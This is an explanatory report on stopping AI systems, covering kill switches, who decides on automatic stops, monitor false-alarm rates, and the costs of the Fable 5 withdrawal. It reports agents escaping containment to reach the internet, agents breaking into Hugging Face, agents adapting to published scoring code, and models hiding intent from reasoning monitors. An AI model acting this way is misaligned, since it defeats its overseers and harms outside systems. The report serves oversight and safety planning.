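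Powering off is the broadest measure, but it is complicated for a large model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch. Data-centre software often restarts a failed program on another machine, so staff need to disable this feature before they cut the power. Switching off a very large installation all at once can also disturb the electricity grid.

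Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants shutdown controls built into hardware. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he told a conference in September 2025 that much safety work takes place in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that someone can disconnect it. He proposed real-time kill switches in AI clusters, along with sensors that detect abnormal behaviour. These controls would still work if the software above them had failed. But they would also attract attackers, since anyone who took them over could shut down a great deal of computing at once.

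### What a stop does not undo

Even a perfect shutdown does not undo what an AI system has already done. In December 2025, Google's coding platform Antigravity reportedly deleted everything on a user's hard drive, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*. The article also mentions a report that an agent disrupted a cost-analysis system at Amazon Web Services for 13 hours. Amazon disputes this and blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action.

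Money is often hard to recover once it has been sent. A company can cancel a payment still in its own queue, but after the payment has gone out, the company may need help from a bank or the recipient to get it back. In the retailer's example, revoking the payment key prevents new refunds but doesn't retrieve those that customers have already received.

Restoring a backup can also erase legitimate changes. Suppose an agent corrupts 400 customer addresses in an hour, while staff correctly update 50 others. Restoring the previous backup would repair the 400 addresses but lose the staff's updates. To reverse only the agent's changes, the company needs a log of who made each change and what the record contained before. The agent must not be able to alter or delete the log, and the NCSC advises making such logs impossible to alter where feasible.

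Jobs that an AI system has queued can cause harm after everyone believes the system is off. An agent might schedule a mailing for midnight or leave a batch of orders for the warehouse software to process in the morning. Other programs carry out these jobs, so they will run even if the agent has been stopped. Staff therefore have to search the queues and schedules the agent could write to, and hold anything it added until someone has checked it.

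Some of the work will already have passed to other organisations. A supplier may have started to fill a false order, or another company's agent may have acted on a message. Only they can stop what happens next, and they have to know that something is wrong. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy to trace, for example by using internet addresses that others can look up or adding identifying details to outgoing messages. Someone who receives a strange request can then work out whom to contact, and may notice the problem before the agent's owner does.

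Companies can reduce all of these effects by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. If a company holds every payment for an hour, and can detect a fault and stop the system within that hour, it can cancel all of the faulty payments before any money leaves. In general, the hold has to last longer than it takes to detect a fault and stop the system. Legitimate payments wait too, so companies may want to hold only large payments, deletions and messages to many people.

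Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded in August 2026 to incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet. He said that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough, and called for strong safeguards from the outset and real-time oversight.

### Openly released weights

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. They can later take down the download page, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. These copies run on machines the developer does not control, so the developer cannot block requests to them or shut them down. If the developer releases a safer version, only users who choose to install it will benefit.

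Criminals already use open models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes programs such as ARTEX, which use multiple agents to look for weaknesses in computer systems. These programs were built for legitimate security testing, but attackers now use them too, often with open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The security firm Infrawatch has found 10,848 services running such programs on 8,105 hosts.

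These figures don't show how many of the services use open models. If attackers rely on resold access to a commercial model, its developer can still block the accounts. If they use open weights, somebody would have to shut down the machines, which probably belong to many owners in several countries. A hosting company can disconnect the machines in its own data centres if it learns what they are being used for.

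The NCSC's advice of 24 November 2026 therefore concentrates on protecting the targets. It recommends closing services the public doesn't need to reach, fixing known weaknesses, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting decoys that give early warning of an attack. These measures make attacks less effective but don't stop the models behind them.

A business that runs an open model on its own servers can end the process, cut the network connection or switch off the machine without asking the developer or a cloud host. It also has to do this itself, because no developer is watching for misuse and no one else can stop the model at night if the staff don't answer the phone.

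## When should software decide to stop it?

On 20 September 2026, software at OpenAI failed to stop a training run automatically when it should have. An agent without permission to use the live internet had got around its restrictions and was questioning a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitoring program raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

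| Part of the time to stop | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Detection | Up to 15 minutes |
| Decision | 3 minutes to acknowledge the alert, then probably most of the next 2.5 hours |
| Execution | Unclear, probably a few minutes |

Detection took less than a tenth of the total time of about 168 minutes. Most of the rest was probably spent deciding whether to stop it, since OpenAI, as quoted by NDTV, said the lack of an automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

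The automation may therefore have made the delay longer. If OpenAI had never had an automatic stop, the person who acknowledged the alert would have known that the decision was theirs. Staff who expect software to stop anything dangerous can assume that it has cleared any job that is still running. So an automatic stop should raise a second alarm if the job is still running a minute after the order, and staff should treat that alarm as an instruction to stop the job by hand.

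The delay probably did little damage, since the agent was only trying to identify the author of a blog post. But the incident exposed a weakness in OpenAI's planning. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect this attempt, but detection didn't help until somebody acted on it.

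OpenAI has since connected its monitoring to Control Room. The Insider reports that the monitor, which is itself an AI model, can now order Control Room to stop a job. If that link had existed and worked in September, the run would have ended about 16 minutes after the agent's behaviour began.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, most of the delay was in detection. Agents in an OpenAI security evaluation got onto the internet without permission, shared what they found with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the break-in from 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI's own security alert came only on 19 July, about eight days after the break-in began. Staff began stopping the evaluation that day and linked the attack to their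 agents on 20 July.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting) for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many training runs and most of its in-house coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

People had also seen warning signs in late May, when an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' earlier activity was. They had the damaged service repaired and let the evaluations resume, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. One advantage of an automatic stop is that it doesn't depend on a warning reaching the right manager.

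OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, people would have had time to stop the evaluation themselves. But the company also says it used findings from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this type of behaviour. A monitor tuned on one incident should do well on it but may do worse on the next.

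The events of September therefore support letting software decide more strongly than the events of July do, because an automatic stop needs an alert to trigger it.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI set a deadline for human decisions after the July incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

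The important part of OpenAI's rule is that it makes a pause the default when there is doubt. An engineer on call usually needs a good reason to stop something expensive, so one who is unsure tends to wait. Under the rule, staff can pause before they diagnose the problem, whereas Knight Capital's staff tried to diagnose theirs while the losses grew.

Thirty minutes is still a long time for software. The 1,000 agents in the Control Room example take 12,000 actions a minute:

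12,000 actions × 30 minutes = 360,000 actions

The full delay could be longer, because OpenAI has a separate target of raising the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system first picks up the activity. If both periods run to their limits, the agents can take 720,000 actions. Control Room's maximum delay of 35 seconds adds only 7,000, so OpenAI would gain far more by shortening the decision than by eliminating those 35 seconds. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* similarly questions whether a 30-minute monitoring delay suits the speed of agents, and whether human reviewers can keep up with the amount of code agents change.

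The September incident happened a month after OpenAI announced the rule, yet the run continued for about five times the limit. The rule applies only to the most severe category of alert, and this alert may not have been in it. If it was, the rule failed because it still needed a person to act when the time ran out.

Software could enforce the deadline instead. A timer would start with the alert and pause the job after 30 minutes unless a named person had recorded why the alert was false. In September, this would have ended the run about two hours sooner. People would still get to decide first, and software would act only if they had not. Staff who have dismissed dozens of false alarms may start dismissing alerts just to stop the timer, so someone should regularly check a sample of the reasons they give.

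A developer can also slow the agents down while people investigate. If software limited each of the 1,000 agents to one action a minute, they could take 30,000 actions in half an hour instead of 360,000. Such a limit is easier to justify on weak evidence than a stop is, because agents that turn out to be harmless still finish their work, only later.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, though this varies widely by type of work. At that rate, a developer that spends $10 million a month on monitored inference would pay about $2 million more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the extra computing and has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors.

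The system works in stages to limit the expense. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the whole session. OpenAI requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during training or evaluation. The requirement covers all tool use by Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities.

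Reading a model's reasoning has limits that more computing power may not remove. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives. The Next Web also cites earlier OpenAI research which found that the method misses some misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent. Hidden intent is a particular risk if developers train a model to avoid reasoning that sets off the monitor, since the model may learn to leave out the incriminating steps and still misbehave.

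OpenAI says it aims for a graded set of responses, up to fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. It told two members of Congress on 2 September that it was building automated shutdown, but The Next Web (2026) noted that people were still making the decisions then. Now that the monitor can send commands to Control Room, the number of false alarms matters more.

### Why most alerts are false

When dangerous behaviour is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 1,000,000 jobs, of which 10 are dangerous. The monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

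- true alerts: 10 × 90% = 9
- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.1% = about 1,000
- true share: 9 ÷ 1,009 = about 0.9%

If software stopped a job at every alert, it would make about 111 needless stops for each useful one. That would be worthwhile only if a useful stop prevented more than 111 times as much harm as a needless stop caused. Having people check all 1,009 alerts would take about 500 hours of work to find nine dangerous jobs, if each check took one person half an hour.

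A second check helps a great deal. Suppose a more powerful monitor examines only the flagged jobs, and confirms 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones:

- true alerts: 9 × 90% = 8.1
- false alerts: 1,000 × 5% = 50
- true share: 8.1 ÷ 58.1 = about 14%

With the second check, there are about six needless stops for each useful one, but the system misses about two of the ten dangerous jobs instead of one. If the check took five minutes, the 1,000 agents in the earlier example could take another 60,000 actions before it finished. The developer could prevent most of these actions by pausing each flagged job during the check, which would mean about 1,000 short interruptions.

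A detection rate of 90% may also be optimistic. Anthropic ran 10 monitoring trials on 40 simulated attacks, and its system missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time, according to Axios. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to detect. If the first monitor in the example caught only half of the dangerous jobs, the share of true alarms after the second check would fall to about 8%. The two checks together would also miss five or six of the ten dangerous jobs, and a rule about who decides to stop a job can't help if the job is never flagged.

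The share of alerts that are real also depends heavily on how common dangerous behaviour is. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. If dangerous jobs were 100 times as common in the example, or 1,000 in the million, the first monitor would produce about 900 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so nearly half of its alerts would be real.

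The same alert justifies a faster response in a hacking evaluation with reduced safeguards than in a customer's chat. Interrupting the evaluation is also less disruptive. OpenAI could reasonably let software stop such evaluations on a single alert while requiring a second check for its public products.

### Trading halts

For decades, stock exchanges have used preset rules to halt trading automatically. In the crash of 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by nearly 23% in one day. US exchanges responded by introducing automatic market-wide halts. Under the rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, a broader index, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13% below. These two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market until the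 next trading day.

The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The market reopened after 15 minutes each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. Prices might have steadied anyway, so this doesn't prove that the halts prevented a worse fall. But it shows that a broad automatic stop can be tolerable if it is short and everyone knows in advance how it will end.

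China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening. The loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed, so the market closed for the day after only about 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

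It blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins and so trigger it. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt investors had good reason to fear that the market would soon close before they could sell. The first two US thresholds are six points apart. Investors' existing worries about China's currency and the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders also contributed to the falls.

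An AI agent could also adapt to a threshold. In July, some of OpenAI's agents found the published scoring code for their test and changed their plans to suit it. Agents that learned what sets off a monitor might stay just below the limit or rush to finish before they are stopped. Developers should therefore keep the exact thresholds and the monitor's code where their agents can't read them.

Developers can also test an automatic stop before letting it stop any jobs. For a few weeks, the software records when it would have stopped a job, and staff check whether each stop would have been justified. The developer can then replace the invented 0.1% with a measured false-alarm rate. The trial can't show how people or agents would react to actual stops, which was the problem in China.

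### Reactor trips

The strongest case for automation comes from nuclear power. If a reactor's power, pressure or temperature passes a set limit, its protection system stops the nuclear reaction without waiting for an operator, which is called a reactor trip, or scram. In a common design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The protection system cuts their current, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. They also fall if the electricity fails, so the design is fail-closed.

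Many reactors measure each of these conditions through four separate channels and trip when at least two signal a problem. If each channel has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the channels fail independently, the chance of a needless trip is about 0.06%. If each also has a 1% chance of missing a real problem, the chance that the system misses it is about 4 in a million. Requiring signals from two of four channels reduces both kinds of error, whereas the second check in the AI example reduced false alarms but increased the number of dangerous jobs missed.

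The same method would work very well for AI if the monitors were equally independent. Four monitors, each as accurate as the first one in the example, would produce about ten true alerts and six false ones over the million jobs. But AI monitors are unlikely to fail independently if they read the same misleading reasoning, or if the developer built them all from the same model. If each monitor cost as much as OpenAI's, four full monitors might also add 80% to the cost of the work they cover. Two or three monitors that look at different evidence, such as network traffic, logins and the model's reasoning, may be a better use of the money.

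The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 shows what can happen when people override an automatic system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, and emergency pumps began supplying cooling water. Operators misunderstood their instruments, believed there was too much water in the system, and cut the flow. About half of the core melted.

German reactor standards require automatic systems to handle a design-basis accident, one the plant was built to withstand, for the first 30 minutes without operator action. Staff can use that time to work out what has happened. OpenAI's rule also gives people 30 minutes to investigate, but the activity can continue during that time.

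Reactor trips also interrupt electricity production and cause wear on the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts unplanned trips, and a plant with more than three in 7,000 hours of operation (most of a year) can expect extra inspections. A trip also doesn't remove all the danger, because just after shutdown a reactor core still produces about 6% or 7% of its full heat and needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

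Automatic stops at reactors and stock exchanges respond to directly measurable quantities, such as pressure or a share index, but an AI monitor often has to judge what an agent is trying to do. Some AI triggers can also be checked directly, such as a payment above a limit, a connection to a forbidden address or the use of a revoked password. Software can act on these with less risk of a false alarm than on a judgement about a model's intentions.

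### Which stops to automate

Automation is best for narrow, easily reversed stops that would do little harm if mistaken. Broad or permanent stops generally need a person to decide, because a false alarm can do serious harm and the right choice depends on who is relying on the system.

| Stop | Who should decide | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing one agent's session | Software | The user can resume it within minutes |
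| Holding an unusually large payment | Software | A mistake delays the payment but doesn't cancel it |
| Stopping one research job | Software, with a person approving the restart | A mistake mostly wastes computing time |
| Moving every customer to an older model | A person, while software slows the faulty model | The older model may have the same fault |
| Closing a service that hospitals use | A trained person on call | A sudden loss could hurt patients |
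| Deleting a model's weights | At least two people | Nobody can undo it |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a broad pause ordered by the company and narrower ones triggered by software. When a model built for long tasks behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, the company paused access to it while staff wrote new tests and improved its training. They also added a monitor that can pause a single session until the user responds.

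Supporters of wider automation can reply that people are too slow in the worst emergencies. A group of agents might spread through a company's systems in minutes, at night, while the only person with authority to stop them is asleep or worrying about the cost of a shutdown. This is a good argument for automating some broad stops, if the trigger is a measurable fact and the interruption does little harm. Control Room's fail-closed rule is already such a stop.

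There are also reasons to be careful with narrow stops. An attacker who learns what sets off the monitor could trigger it deliberately to disable a competitor's customer-service agents. A bad software update could make the monitor flag every session, causing thousands of small pauses that amount to an outage. One remedy is to require a person's approval once software has stopped a set number of jobs in an hour. But a real attack by many agents would also cause a sudden rise in stops, and the limit would then delay stopping the attackers. In a research cluster, where interruptions do little harm, the software should probably keep stopping jobs after it reaches the limit. In a public service that people depend on, it should slow the remaining agents and page someone.

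## What does a sudden shutdown cost?

Stopping a service that people depend on can itself cause harm, but companies seldom publish figures on it. The clearest recent case is the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version of the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

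### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawal

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave the order in a letter. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he told Anthropic to stop exporting the models to any country or providing them to any foreign national without a licence. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy them, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

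According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | One developer's access to Fable 5 ends |
| 26 June | The government clears Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions |
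| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Even customers who read Anthropic's statement that Friday evening had only about an hour to prepare for losing Fable 5. Willison (2026), a software developer, still had access at 9:01 p.m., after Anthropic had published the statement. His script, which sent the model a short message about once a minute, failed at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

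Fable 5 was off for 18 or 19 days, depending on whether the count ends when the government lifted the controls or when customers got the model back. Some customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services probably waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore access there "as quickly as possible". Mythos 5 came back after two weeks for institutions that Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes as major companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the controls still applied to every organisation the administration had not approved.

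### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models kept working, so for many users the immediate loss was in quality. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) relays the company's notice to developers that open Fable 5 sessions would end in an error and new sessions would run on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Requests from other companies' software would fail, so those companies had to choose another model themselves.

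Subscribers also lost most of an introductory offer. Their plans included the model at no extra cost until 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, so the shutdown took away the last ten days. Anthropic made up for this after the relaunch by including Fable 5 again, at first for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage. It extended that offer to 12 July after complaints, as Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, also describes partial refunds for people who upgraded between 9 and 14 June, but gives no total.

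Most claims of wider damage come without figures. The British MP Alistair Carns, quoted by CXM (2026), said British hospitals were piloting the model, but he documented no harm to patients. Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that businesses, public agencies and researchers had come to rely on advanced AI. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), gives no estimate of what those groups lost.

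Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) notes that Fable 5 had been live for only three days, which limited the immediate impact. Losing a model that customers have used for a year would be much more disruptive. The US Department of War's break with Anthropic over military uses of its models shows how long switching can take. About three months after dropping the company, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows elsewhere, according to Fortune (2026), so up to a third may still have depended on Anthropic.

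### The provider's revenue

Anthropic earned $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), which summarises the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. The quarter had 2,184 hours:

$11.56 billion ÷ 2,184 hours = about $5.3 million an hour

A better figure for a shutdown of all Anthropic's models today is about $7.6 million an hour. This assumes third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, a Bloomberg figure cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

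At the second-quarter rate, 18 days of revenue would be about $2.3 billion. Anthropic cannot have lost nearly that much, because the figure covers all of its models and only two were off. Suppose those two would have brought in 20% of its revenue, and three-quarters of that spending moved to Opus 4.8:

$2.3 billion × 20% × 25% = about $115 million

Both percentages are invented, but any plausible ones give a result far below the ceiling. Some of the remaining demand would also have come back later, since a programmer who put off a difficult job until the model returned would still pay for it in July.

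Subscriptions also protect a provider's revenue, since customers keep paying their monthly fee unless they cancel or get a refund. This protection is limited for Anthropic, which says in its prospectus that most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

Anthropic's accounts show no obvious loss from the shutdown. Nearly all of it fell in the second quarter, when revenue was more than double the first quarter's $4.7 billion and the company made an operating profit of $974 million. But a company growing this fast could lose $100 million without a visible effect on the quarterly total. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi attributes to other causes, including stronger competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of several Claude models.

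The hourly figure is a ceiling only for sales lost during the shutdown and does not include customers who leave for good. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about 5% each. At the third-quarter rate, losing one such customer would cost about $3.4 billion a year, more than the ceiling for the whole 18 days. Nobody has shown that the June shutdown drove away a customer of that size.

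Its effect on investors is equally uncertain. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had put the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by 21 May 2027 at about 88%. It lowered that estimate to 78% because it expected regulators to spend longer examining the new risk. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, so any delay may be small.

After a sudden shutdown, a provider's costs don't fall as quickly as its sales. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and most of these contracts cannot be cancelled. In June it could use the spare servers for its other models or for research. If it had to shut everything down, it would still be paying for servers that brought in no revenue.

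### Evidence from outages and bans

Researchers can use ordinary outages to study how much people depend on an AI system, because outages usually have nothing to do with how much people need the system that day. Most of the data, however, measures the reliability of services and not how the outages affect customers. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) compared eight services and found that failures of ChatGPT were less frequent than failures of Anthropic's Claude but took longer to resolve.

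In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that share trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just been in the news. Some investors were apparently using the chatbot to interpret the news and traded less without it. The fall in trading isn't necessarily a loss, since hasty trades can be bad ones.

Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023 is a closer parallel to June 2026. The country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and the company blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. In their first paper, which covered more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, they found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

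Their later analysis of more than 36,000 users complicated this result. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. It is therefore uncertain whether losing ChatGPT helps or hurts programmers on average. The research also predates widespread use of agents, whose work may be harder for people to take over than a chatbot's.

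### Stopping a task halfway

An agent that stops partway through a job can leave things worse than if it had never started. Suppose an agent is paying 500 employees $3,000 each and stops after 300 payments. If staff run the job again from the beginning, they pay $900,000 twice. If they assume the job finished, 200 people don't get paid. They need a reliable record of each payment, and finding one may take longer than the shutdown.

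Other interruptions are dangerous because the agent has temporarily removed a protection. It might turn off a firewall to install an update, or silence an alarm while it tests a sensor, and lose access to its model before turning either back on. Switching to another model does not solve the problem if the new one has no record of what the old one changed. When Anthropic ended open Fable 5 sessions with an error, any agent in the middle of such a job would have stopped partway through.

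Sometimes the interruption is still the better choice. If the agent is sending payments to a thief, stopping it is worth delaying 200 salaries. The person deciding needs to know roughly what the agent is doing, and a provider with millions of customers can't know this for each customer's agent.

### Health care, emergency services and finance

The best evidence about sudden failures in hospitals comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Tully and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Network Open*) detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 directly concerned patient care, including access to health records and scans. CrowdStrike disputed the study's methods, and the researchers did not measure whether any patients were harmed.

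The same failure disrupted emergency call centres in several US states and grounded thousands of flights. Parametrix, an insurance company that specialises in cloud outages, used a model to estimate that the failure cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion. It put the losses at about $1.9 billion in health care and about $1.1 billion in banking.

Few hospitals depend on one AI model as heavily as they depend on Windows. A doctor who loses an AI note-taker can type the notes. Losing software that flags possible strokes on brain scans is more serious, because treatment may start later. The harm depends on the task, so the number of hospitals that use AI is a poor measure of how dangerous a shutdown would be.

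Doctors may also get worse at working without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something other than AI may explain the drop. If AI caused it, care after a shutdown would be worse than it was before the AI was introduced.

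### The effect on the electricity grid

Anthropic could withdraw its models in June without switching off any machines. Powering off a large data centre also disturbs the power grid, because operators have to keep supply and demand in balance from second to second. When a large user disconnects, frequency and voltage rise until generators and other equipment adjust.

On 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia unintentionally removed about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand from the grid almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, traced the event to a failed surge protector on a high-voltage line. The line's automatic controls repeatedly tried to reconnect it, causing six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds. Many data centres had backup systems that switched to local power after three drops in a minute.

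Frequency rose from 60 to about 60.05 hertz, and local voltage reached about 7% above normal. Operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting equipment that normally supports it. Staff had to reconnect the data centres by hand, so demand returned more gradually than it had dropped. NERC did not consider the event a serious threat to reliability, but warned that the risk would grow with the size of data centres.

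The computers in Virginia kept running on backup power rather than shutting down, but a developer that cut power to a 1,000 MW site would still affect the grid two-thirds as much as the Virginia event did. Stopping the site's work through software would also reduce demand sharply, because idle processors use much less electricity. Reducing the load by 50 MW a minute would take 20 minutes, which is easier on the grid but far too slow if the danger is spreading in seconds.

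High voltage can do much more damage in a grid that is already unstable. On 28 April 2025, rising voltage disconnected one generator after another in Spain, and most of Spain and Portugal lost power. Data centres did not cause that blackout. Most AI incidents would not require cutting close to 1,000 MW, because a single faulty job or model uses only part of a site's power.

### Who pays

| Cost | Who bears most of it |
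|---|---|
| Sales lost during the shutdown | The provider |
| Servers standing idle | The provider, if its contracts charge regardless of use |
| Changing models and repeating unfinished work | Business customers |
| Late payments, delayed care and other lost services | The customers' own customers and patients |
| Keeping the grid stable | Grid operators, and eventually people who pay for electricity |

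Customers usually bear much of the loss themselves under their contracts. Delta Air Lines said the CrowdStrike failure cost it about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. Gartner points out that most business agreements for AI were not written with a government suspension in mind. A customer whose product failed in June may therefore have had no clear right to compensation.

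Since a provider pays only part of each cost, its best choice can differ from the public's. In these two invented cases, it makes the wrong choice in opposite directions:

| Case | Expected cost of staying on | Cost of stopping | Cheapest for everyone | Cheapest for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault mainly harms outsiders | $50 million, with the provider paying $5 million | $30 million, with the provider paying $10 million | Stop | Stay on |
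| A small risk carries a large penalty | $10 million, with the provider paying $8 million | $42 million, with the provider paying $2 million | Stay on | Stop |

Making the provider liable for more of the harm would correct the first case, but it could make the second more common. A provider that pays for every injury its model causes, but not for any caused by shutting the model down, will tend to shut it down too readily.

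Governments face a similar problem. The Commerce Department did not have to compensate Anthropic for lost sales or its customers for the disruption. The shutdown's security benefit is also disputed. By Anthropic's account, the government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic says several weaker models that stayed on sale found the same flaws. If so, the shutdown prevented little of the harm described in the report. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter, that foreign military intelligence might use the models.

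## How can services continue without the system?

Customers can avoid much of the damage from a shutdown by preparing a fallback that does the work while the AI system is off. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

### Falling back to another model

An earlier version of the same model is usually the quickest fallback, because it accepts similar requests and the customer already has a contract for it. But it may have the same fault, so the developer in the hijacking scenario does not restore any earlier model until it has checked for that fault. The check could take days, and customers would need another fallback in the meantime.

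The earlier version may also no longer be available. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, three days after the order to suspend Fable 5. Anyone who had fallen back to Opus 4 after the order would have had to switch again within three days.

To prepare, a customer should run typical requests on the older version and check that it can handle the full load. The developer should keep the inputs that caused past faults and try them on every version it might bring back.

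Another provider's model still works if the first company's servers are down or a government has ordered all of that company's models off, but it behaves differently from the model it replaces. A prompt that makes one model return a bare list of invoice amounts may make another add a friendly sentence at the top, and the accounting software that reads the list may fail. Models from the same company can also differ. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards return an error if a request changes the "temperature", a setting that controls how varied the answers are, so software written for an older Claude model may stop working on a newer one.

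Capacity is a bigger problem if many customers switch at once. Suppose three providers handle 40%, 30% and 30% of all requests, and each normally uses 80% of its capacity. If the largest shuts down, the other two have this much room:

60% ÷ 0.8 − 60% = 15%

Other providers can take 15 of every 40 displaced requests, and the remaining 25 fail or wait. Providers would presumably serve their existing customers first, so an account opened on the day of the shutdown may be of little use.

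The second model may not be independent of the first. A product from a different company can use the same model underneath. In O'Brien and colleagues' leaked-model scenario, regulators and developers hold emergency meetings on whether to withdraw other companies' models, because the same attack could get past those models' safeguards.

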